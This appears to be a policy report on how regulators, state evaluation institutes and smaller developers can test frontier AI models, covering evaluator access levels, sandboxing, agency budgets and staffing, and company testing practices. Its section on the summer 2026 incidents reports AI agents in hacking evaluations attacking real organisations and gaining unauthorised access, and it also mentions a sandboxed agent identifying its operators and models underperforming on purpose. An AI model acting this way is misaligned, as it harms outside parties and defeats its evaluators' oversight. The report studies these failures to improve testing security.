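Funding alone doesn't give an office access to the version of a model it needs to test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level sets what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them, and how long they have.

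| Level | What evaluators can do | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model before release, including versions without safety training; read its reasoning; switch safety filters on and off | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, design and performance of the filters, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also train the model further on their own data, control how it picks words, and see the probability it gives each word | Also the methods behind the company's own tests, and the settings of the released product | At least 20 business days |
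| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity, and examine the filters directly | Also the contents of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The extra access makes tests more accurate and sometimes cheaper. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first and picks B 60% of the time. An evaluator with AL1 has to ask the question repeatedly to estimate that percentage, while one with AL2 can get it from a single request. With AL2, evaluators can also train a model on a few examples to bring out a harmful ability that safety training has suppressed. With AL3, they can look inside the model for signs that it is underperforming on purpose.

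The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define this in detail. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum, suitable for a minor update to a model. They consider AL2 suitable when capabilities jump, and AL3 when they jump so far that the decision to release depends on the tests. These levels aren't part of the Code, so a company could argue for a different reading. Access in practice has often fallen short of even the lowest level. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

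Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. A leak could expose their designs or show criminals how to get past the filters, and staff have to supervise the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with tools from other industries, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, and that AL2 is already feasible. They wrote this in January 2026, before the incidents of that summer gave companies another reason for caution.

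### What an ordinary paid connection can't test

A customer with a paid account has less access than AL1 provides. The customer can test the model only after it goes on sale, with its safeguards on and often with its full reasoning hidden. These limits make no difference for many published tests. The engineer can still run the sweater questions, mathematics benchmarks, tests of how often a model refuses to help criminals, and office tasks in which an agent might leak private information. An ordinary account is the best choice for the last two, since the public uses the model with its safeguards on.

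When an office tests a model for dangerous abilities through an ordinary account, such as with a published set of hacking puzzles, the provider's filters may block some of the attempts. A low score could then mean that the model can't hack or that the filters work. In tests reported on 2 December 2026, AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network with their cyber safeguards disabled. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An office with a paid account couldn't have repeated that test. The same problem affects tests that ask about biological and chemical weapons.

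Evaluators with only a paid account also cannot use published methods that require further training or access to the model's internal activity, such as the steering tested in *The Elicitation Game*. To test a company's safeguards thoroughly, evaluators need to know which filter stopped a request, but an ordinary customer sees only the refusal. Customers cannot test a model before its release, when a regulator's objection would do the most good.

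Providers also limit how quickly customers can send text, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits can stop evaluators from collecting enough data for a reliable result. At 2 million tokens a minute, the illustrative 10-billion-token test would take about three and a half days if nothing went wrong.

Models that anyone can download avoid most of these problems. An evaluator can inspect them, retrain them and keep the same version as long as needed, though running the largest ones takes expensive hardware. They are also close enough to the leading models to deserve a regulator's attention. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A regulator without a company's cooperation could learn a good deal from them about which capabilities will soon be widely available, but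 not what a particular company's new model can do.

Even a well-connected evaluator like AISI can lose access to models, because it depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. In September 2026 it disclosed that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and press reports said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on any arrangement being permanent. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, but a national inspectorate or a small company has neither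 that power nor AISI's relationships with the companies.

### Sandboxes

Without a sandbox, an agent's mistake in a test can delete files or send real messages. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes the institute's three free sandboxing plug-ins for Inspect. The simplest uses containers, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer but share its operating system. Another starts and stops large numbers of containers as needed. The third, for high-risk tests, uses virtual machines, which simulate complete computers with their own operating systems and are harder to break out of.

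AISI's guidance asks evaluators to consider three kinds of isolation separately:

- **Tooling** covers what the agent can do at all, such as whether it can run code or only look up a resident's notes.
- **Host** covers whether the agent can break out of the sandbox and damage the computer underneath.
- **Network** covers which other computers the agent can reach, including over the internet.

A sandbox that is secure in some respects can still reveal information to the agent inside it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform had worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and some of its recent research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. A model that can do that may also work out that it is being tested.

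### The incidents of summer 2026

AISI's own experience shows how one open route out of a test environment can let agents affect people outside it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, during a routine hacking evaluation, some of the agents under test took harmful actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, partly because members of the public were careful. It stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem.

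The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to escape. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, as a real attacker would have, and had switched off the companies' cyber filters. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Some runs had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules. But agents also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions, so fixing the prompt wouldn't have been enough.

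Other experienced testers had similar trouble. The Indian Express reported in August that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking evaluations and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these cases to a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies the evaluator as Irregular, which ran the token-budget study with AISI, and reports that the firm was also involved in incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

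The two rates, about 1 run in 12 at AISI and 1 in 47,000 at Anthropic, aren't directly comparable. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and was testing an unusually hard task, while in Anthropic's cases the agents were supposed to have no access. If the lower rate applied, a small office that ran 200 attempts would almost certainly see nothing go wrong and might conclude that its environment was safe.

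AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on security. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had restricted internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and changed how it designs them, and that it was resuming most of its testing. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access. Before these changes, a general security alarm had caught the problem after the fact, and the NCSC warned in August that detection alone would not be enough.

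### What this means for less experienced evaluators

Companies have begun to make access conditional on security. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that outside organisations testing Anthropic's models with reduced cyber safeguards must now use isolated systems with no internet access by default, check those systems beforehand, and watch the model throughout the test. ITPro adds that these organisations must find out whether any of the tasks are impossible. The rules are sensible, but they make it harder to get the access that dangerous-capability tests require. An office that can't meet them will have to test the version with safeguards on or ask a better-equipped body to run the test.

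On 16 October 2026 CAISI and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, evaluators should let an agent reach only an approved list of addresses, and should test the controls before relying on them. After an incident, they should check that the monitoring and the shutdown mechanism work before restarting. An office's only engineer could follow much of this advice for a small test, but she would have trouble attacking her own controls to test them, because that takes different skills from running a benchmark.

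The safest approach is to give the agent no more access than the question requires. A care inspectorate can answer most of its questions without an agent. If it later wants to test an assistant that sends messages to families, the engineer can build an imitation mail server inside the sandbox, with invented relatives and no outside connection. An imitation may miss faults that appear only in the real service, but no real family would receive a wrong message.

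For long hacking tests with the safeguards off, the engineer would need someone to watch every run, including at night, with the authority to stop one at once. A generous token budget gives a fairer measure of what the agent can do, but it also gives the agent more time to try routes that nobody anticipated. AISI has £360 million of government money, against about $10 million this year for CAISI, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in May 2026. Even so, when its agents began acting outside their task on a Saturday, its security alarm did not go off until the following Tuesday morning.

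## What regulators and state evaluation institutes can do with published methods

To use an evaluation, a public body needs staff who can run or check it and the legal power to act on the result, and few bodies have both. AISI has the engineers to test an agent on a simulated corporate network, but it can't order the agent's developer to fix anything. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to take a model off the market, and it has about 40 people to assess whether it should. Sector regulators, such as the care inspectorate, can penalise businesses that use AI but usually have no authority over the companies that train the models, and there is little evidence that they employ people who test models.

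### The AI Office's staff

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office missed that target. In August 2026 a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to the Swedish news article *EU blir världens AI-polis* in Dagens PS.

Only a minority of these people supervise the most capable models, and sources differ on how many. Between April and August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Dagens PS cites the AI researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate that about 35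 people specifically supervise the most powerful models. The two figures probably count different people, since not everyone in a safety unit supervises companies full-time. Both are far below the 150 or more that Dagens PS estimates the work will require.

Pay is one reason for the slow hiring. Transformer found job postings offering lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. But AISI can't match the companies' pay either, and it hired much faster. It launched in 2023 and had about 250 people by August 2025, about 90 of them technical.

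Much of the difference seems to come from hiring rules. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and it is under pressure to spread its jobs among 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this spread is a political wish rather than a written requirement. Hiring takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. AISI can pay more than the usual civil-service rate and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025.

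Senior posts have been hard to fill too. Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, who evaluates general-purpose models, closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* on 2 December 2026 that the office now has an adviser in the post.

### The AI Office's powers and how it has used them

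Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the order in which the office can act. It starts by demanding documents. If they aren't enough, or if its scientific panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint panel members to do so. The company has to provide access, which can include source code. If the office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order changes, restrict the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled. A company can also offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

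It began requesting information within a month. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because the 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

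It is less clear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies in all. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (October 2026) says the Commission is reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies. Mondaq's more detailed account says that more than 30 companies received a separate set of requests, about copyright and training data, and that the Commission hasn't identified the recipients of the safety questions. So the office could now be checking the evaluations of far fewer than 30 companies.

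On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A few days later, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was still building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments.

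The summer's incidents also raised a question about how far the office's powers reach. Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews on 14 October 2026 (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If she is wrong, the office will have little authority at the stage where outsiders know least. The office can't buy access to a model that is still in testing, so it can't use published methods on the model unless the company lets it in.

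The office's workload is also growing. Besides general-purpose models, it now supervises AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms. On 2 December 2026 it began sharing responsibility with national authorities for a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

### Buying in the skill

The AI Office itself ran published hacking tasks in the International Network's 2025 exercise, alongside British and Australian partners with whom it could compare results. But it has turned to contractors for much of its technical work. It put out a €9.08 million tender in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender notice, listed as the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence act*, calls for contractors to bring in existing evaluation tools and develop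 new ones that will stay private to the Commission. They must also hold workshops with the office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. The thresholds may be the most useful part, since the office will need them to decide how to act on a score.

Some of the winners are publicly known. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that its consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, had won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The office chose Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped it prepare the Code of Practice, to build risk models and tests for sociotechnical risks, which depend on how people and institutions use a model.

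Contracting avoids the hiring rules, but it relies on a small group of people. SecureBio also has a contract with CAISI to build biological tests, and it designed the virology test that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used. It may well be the best choice each time, but if its staff have misunderstood how a novice would go about making a pathogen, the same mistake could appear in the companies' reports and in both governments' checks on them. The office also needs people who can tell whether a contractor's test is any good.

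### Two more European testers

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also test models but have no role in issuing fines under the AI Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, relayed Politico's report that both had begun testing Chinese models that anyone can download.

The Joint Research Centre's study also covers leading American and European systems, and examines their capabilities, shortcomings and risks. The Centre runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and hasn't asked their developers for special access or licences. This is close to what publishers of open tools hope for, which is public bodies testing public models without anyone's permission. But one Commission official told Politico that safety and security weren't the study's main focus, so the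 AI Office may not be able to use much of it as evidence against a company.

ENISA waited longer for access to models it couldn't download. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after the launch in September 2026. It got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 the same month, five months after Anthropic's first announcement in April and about three months after Anthropic agreed in principle. Thirty members of the European Parliament had written to Virkkunen in May asking for ENISA to have access, and the Commission's enforcement powers had started in August. The Commission didn't say whether either made a difference. By the time ENISA had Mythos 5, Anthropic already had a successor, Mythos 5.1.

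### AISI and CAISI

In September 2026, a Bloomberg column in Mint put AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. The £240 million it received from the government in 2025 and the £360 million The New York Times reported in May 2026 evidently cover several years.

Sources give different figures for CAISI's budget because they count different things. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, gives $10 million a year, which is the money Congress provides. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave about $15 million in July because it added half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan. As a result, AP reports that AISI's budget is eight times CAISI's, while Transformer reports that it is almost six times. Both comparisons put AISI's budget at $80–90 million, which is about what £66 million is worth. Transformer also reported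 that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which would mean CAISI had fewer than about 80 people if AISI was still the size it had been in 2025.

CAISI's staff are well regarded, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led alignment work on models at OpenAI. Yet OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI. More of CAISI's published work has been about Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written in August 2026 by a former State Department official, counts five such reports since January 2025. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model never refused to help with hacking or online fraud, while comparable American models almost always refused. CAISI concluded in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek's models lagged behind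 American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In April 2026 it tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

### One week with Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, a few days before the planned release of the model's weights, AISI and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Half of the work relied on a published method, which makes the assessment a good example of what a public body can do with one.

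The institutes ran ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious step, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

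The other half used The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

A lead of 8 points on 41 tasks could be partly luck, but Kimi K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 on the simulated network. Its one success in ten attempts shows that it can break into a small, weakly defended network without help. How often it would succeed is much less certain, because a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly have produced that result. The institutes also note that the network has no defenders and that nothing happens to an agent that sets off an alarm. They add that Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests they could run,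 so their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models.

A smaller office could have repeated some of this. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't interfere, so an ordinary paid account might have been enough to run ExploitBench on it. Ten attempts at up to 100 million tokens each would use at most a billion tokens, or $5,000 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. The office couldn't have repeated the comparison with American models, because the institutes tested those with their safeguards off. It would also have needed a simulated network and a secure place to run it. The cheap part of the work would have given an official most of what they needed to decide whether a new downloadable model was more dangerous than the last one.

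### The order to stop publishing

CAISI has had less success in releasing its results. The former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated.

In June 2026 the White House went further. Gizmodo, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) says that an executive order of 2 June required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for testing models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with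 developers and researchers. Budd, a Republican, asked for CAISI's research to be public as far as possible.

CAISI published its Kimi K3 assessment in July, after the order, so AP's report in November that it had stopped publishing its research was a little too broad. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, made the narrower complaint that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship in models. CAISI also still publishes guidance. On 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments on a draft guide to uplift studies, one of the subjects that the International Network's document had left out.

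The order seems to cover assessments of particular models, not methods. A regulator elsewhere can therefore still learn from CAISI how to run a test, unless the test is classified. But it has fewer results to compare with its own, and that comparison is one of the few ways an office working alone can discover that its setup is broken.

CAISI's position within the government is unstable too. The White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior officials would start answering to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. AP found critics who feared the change would let politics alter or bury its findings, and others who thought it might bring CAISI more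 prominence and money.

More prominence for CAISI might help, because its tests have had little effect on decisions. Earlier in 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, and that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Transformer also wrote that nobody in the federal government or the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

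NIST can't make its guidelines binding, but government contracts can require suppliers to follow them. Just Security gives the example of a NIST document on protecting sensitive government information, which began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. NIST's testing guides could also become contract conditions if government buyers started asking for them.

### Sector and national regulators

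At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and none of them is dedicated to it. On 4 February 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked three of them, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom), whether they could cope. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports their answers.

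The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as equivalent to a 35% cut. That budget pays for all of its work on equality and human rights, and is about a quarter of what AISI spends on AI alone. The three regulators thought existing law largely covered discrimination by AI, and that their main constraint was money and staff. As a result, they do much of their enforcement in response to complaints instead of looking for problems themselves. None of them can approve or refuse an AI product before its release, and none described running an evaluation in Computer Weekly's account.

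Running a test might be the cheapest part of an investigation. If the EHRC suspects that an employer's AI tool for sorting job applications marks women down, staff could submit 300 real applications twice, changing only the name and pronouns, and see whether the rankings change. They would need to test the tool itself, because it adds its own instructions to the model and a published bias benchmark wouldn't capture their effect. At about 3,000 tokens each, the 600 submissions would cost $9 at the illustrative price. The main expense would be people who can get access to the employer's tool and defend the finding if the employer goes to court.

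The EU's AI Act is giving national authorities work that requires technical staff. The ban on sexual images made without consent, described in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A ban like this should be easier to enforce with tests than most rules on AI. If an app produces one such image during an inspection, that is enough to show it can, without any statistical analysis. If inspectors fail to get one, that is weaker evidence that the app can't, since a more persistent user might succeed.

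Every member state must also have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek business report. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, unlike the isolated computer environment that testers call a sandbox. National authorities will give participating companies free technical guidance, so the authorities will need people who can tell a company whether its test is any good.

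New York has assigned enforcement to its new office and testing to the research centre at Binghamton University. The office has no enforcement record yet because the state's law takes effect in January 2027. The office gets engineers without having to hire them, but the centre's results will help only if someone in the office can ask the centre the right questions.

The table compares four of these public bodies.

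| Body | Staff | Money | Power over AI developers | Tests it has run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | About 145, some 35–40 of them on the most capable models (2026) | €46.5 million (2025) | Can demand documents and access, order a recall, and fine | Published hacking tasks, in a joint exercise (2025) |
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff (September 2026) | About £66 million a year (September 2026) | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Many, on leading models with and without safeguards |
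| CAISI (US) | Less than a third of AISI's total (July 2026) | $10 million a year, plus a loan (2026) | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Several Chinese models, and American models under voluntary agreements |
| EHRC (UK) | Not reported at the hearing | £17.1 million a year (February 2026) | Can enforce equality law on how AI is used, but can't approve products | None reported at the hearing |

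Transformer compared the AI Office's €46.5 million, a figure from the think tank Center for Future Generations, with AISI's initial £100 million.

### What has changed since 2024

For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 people from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society between January and April 2024 about whether evaluations could help governments. The report doesn't list regulators among these groups, so it is better evidence of how testers saw the problem than of what regulators could do.

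The institute concluded that existing tests seemed to serve companies' needs or academic curiosity more than the public or regulators. Testing was voluntary, and companies could choose which tests to run. Interviewees said the results didn't always change what a company released. The institute ranked three ways governments might use evaluations, from most to least workable: to gather evidence for policy, to investigate a particular model or company, and to decide whether a model may go on sale.

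Some of this has changed considerably since the interviews ended in April 2024. AISI released Inspect the following month, so much of the free software that an office would now start with was not yet public. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must now evaluate them and test them adversarially. Governments now routinely gather evidence from tests, as the Joint Research Centre and CAISI do, and the AI Office's requests in August 2026 were a first step towards investigations.

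The third use has hardly begun. None of the three British regulators at the hearing can block a product in advance. The clearest case of a government holding back models comes from the United States, and Transformer's reporting suggests that test results counted for little in it. The institute also wanted tests designed for particular regulators. The AI Office is paying for some, but a regulator like the EHRC would still have to write its own. The institute had warned that a government would need enough in-house expertise to have its own confidential tests, but the AI Office is getting much of that expertise from contractors.

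### Judging results without running tests

Regulators might not need to run tests. Medicines regulators don't run most drug trials, but read the company's data, ask questions and decide. The European Commission takes a similar line. In September 2026 Regnier said it was up to companies to prove that their services are safe, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*.

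Reading companies' test records has several advantages for regulators. It takes staff time but no computing budget, and there is no risk of an agent attacking anyone in the process. The AI Office can also demand material that an outside tester would never see, such as the logs of a company's own tests with the safeguards off. Forty people could not rerun every test that the leading companies run, and trying would be a poor use of their time.

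But the comparison with medicines makes AI testing look more mature than it is. A drug company agrees on a trial's design beforehand and follows methods that regulators have argued over for decades, whereas NIST and the International Network were still publishing first versions of their guidance in 2026. Car safety is another precedent. AP points out that in the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars itself, publishes the results and uses them to set standards.

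Judging evaluations is also a skill people learn mostly by doing, as Cohen and Levinthal's work on companies suggests. An engineer who has seen a model pass or fail because of four refusals will ask a company how it counted refusals, while someone who has only read reports may not know that refusals need to be counted.

The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get long-term, employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents. The workshop's questions include which qualifications these evaluators need, how to weigh their past work when it is confidential, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them. Grading evaluators whose best work is confidential would require staff who could do that work themselves.

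A regulator could therefore let others run most tests, but it needs a few people who have run tests recently. It should also sometimes rerun a company's test to check the result. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, and the chance of an audit makes taxpayers report more honestly. Occasional reruns might have the same effect on companies, especially if the regulator picks results close to a threshold and doesn't tell companies in advance which ones it will check. The regulator would need the same access as the company, which the AI Office can demand but AISI can only request.

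Regulators also can't learn about a model from reports if its developer hasn't published any. The former State Department official writes in Just Security that Chinese developers neither test their models rigorously nor publish much about them. The AI Office has sent requests to Chinese companies, but in October the Commission was still reviewing replies to its August letters. In July, two institutes found out what Kimi K3 could do in a week by running the tests themselves.

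## What smaller developers can do with published methods

A company that trains its own model is better placed to test it than the two institutes that tested Kimi K3, because it controls the model and can start long before release. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has neither advantage, but it knows who will use the product and what for. Both kinds of company can download the same tests as AISI, but they learn quite different things from them.

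### Companies that train or adapt models

Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The risk assessment grade covers a company's tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders checked them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The institute had searched each company's documents for tests of whether its flagship model could help make biological or chemical weapons, hack, automate AI research or scheme. It found no mention of any of these tests for the flagship models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

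These companies are just behind the leading laboratories, and they aren't small: Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China. The institute also relies mostly on what companies publish, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer its survey, so an F may mean that a company runs tests but doesn't publish them.

Model cards, the descriptions that developers post alongside their models, give evidence on a wider range of developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in January 2026. About three-quarters mentioned safety, but often only with a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, and without explaining how it was tested or when its safeguards fail. A model's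 popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered safety. The developer mattered far more, with cards from Meta and Google using many more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and even harmless retraining can weaken its safeguards. The developer can't recall the copies, so it needs to know before release what the model will do after tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) looked for tampering tests in the reports on ten widely downloaded model families and found them only for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which had a separate paper on the subject. The other nine included models from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM, companies that could all afford the work. Casper and colleagues caution that a company may have run a test without mentioning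 it.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to score the public documentation of 50 models against a checklist. Leading companies scored about 80% and smaller providers 40–65%. But the score measures how much a company wrote, and a company can write at length about weak tests. xAI was among the highest scorers, yet one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. A regulator that used documentation scores to decide whom to investigate would have passed over xAI.

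### Skill, money or incentive

Companies might leave out tests because they lack the skill, the money or a reason to run them. The most telling case on skill is Z.ai, whose technical report on GLM-5 includes a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 and reported the result in its section on cyber risk. The Future of Life Institute notes that Z.ai's score had nothing to do with risk assessment. Z.ai therefore has the engineers and computing power for that kind of test, though it may still lack people who can judge whether 43.2% is dangerous.

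Cost is a bigger obstacle to using some published methods than others. Running the public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge takes about 7 million tokens if each question uses 2,000, and costs about $37 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, which any company that can train a model can afford. An uplift study with 160 volunteers costs $64,000 in pay alone, a serious expense for a company of 30 people. So is a panel like the one that probed Claude Opus 4.7, which had nine experts in biology and two in chemistry.

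The most likely remaining explanation is that companies just behind the leaders have little incentive to publish results from the cheap tests. A good coding score attracts customers, but a low score on weapons knowledge attracts few, and a high one prompts questions from regulators. The finding by Chae and colleagues on popularity fits this explanation, since developers of popular models would presumably document safety better if their users demanded it. The situation in China fits too, since the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule there on frontier risks, though providers of public AI services have to carry out security assessments. Open-weight developers have a further reason to avoid tampering tests. Casper and colleagues point out that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can expect poor results that it can't do much about.

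Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If a government offered free testing, a company short of money or skill would have good reason to accept, while one that preferred not to know would probably decline. The AI Office can demand unpublished results, which would show whether a company ran a test and kept it private. The office's enforcement powers began two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence for the index, so the index could not capture their effect. If Mistral's next reports include tests for weapons and hacking, the company could probably have run them, or paid someone else to, earlier.

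There is almost no evidence about very small developers, such as a five-person firm that retrains an open model on chemistry papers. The index leaves them out, and most of them won't have a model among the 500 most downloaded. The studies of model documentation also can't show why a test is missing, because the researchers didn't interview developers.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

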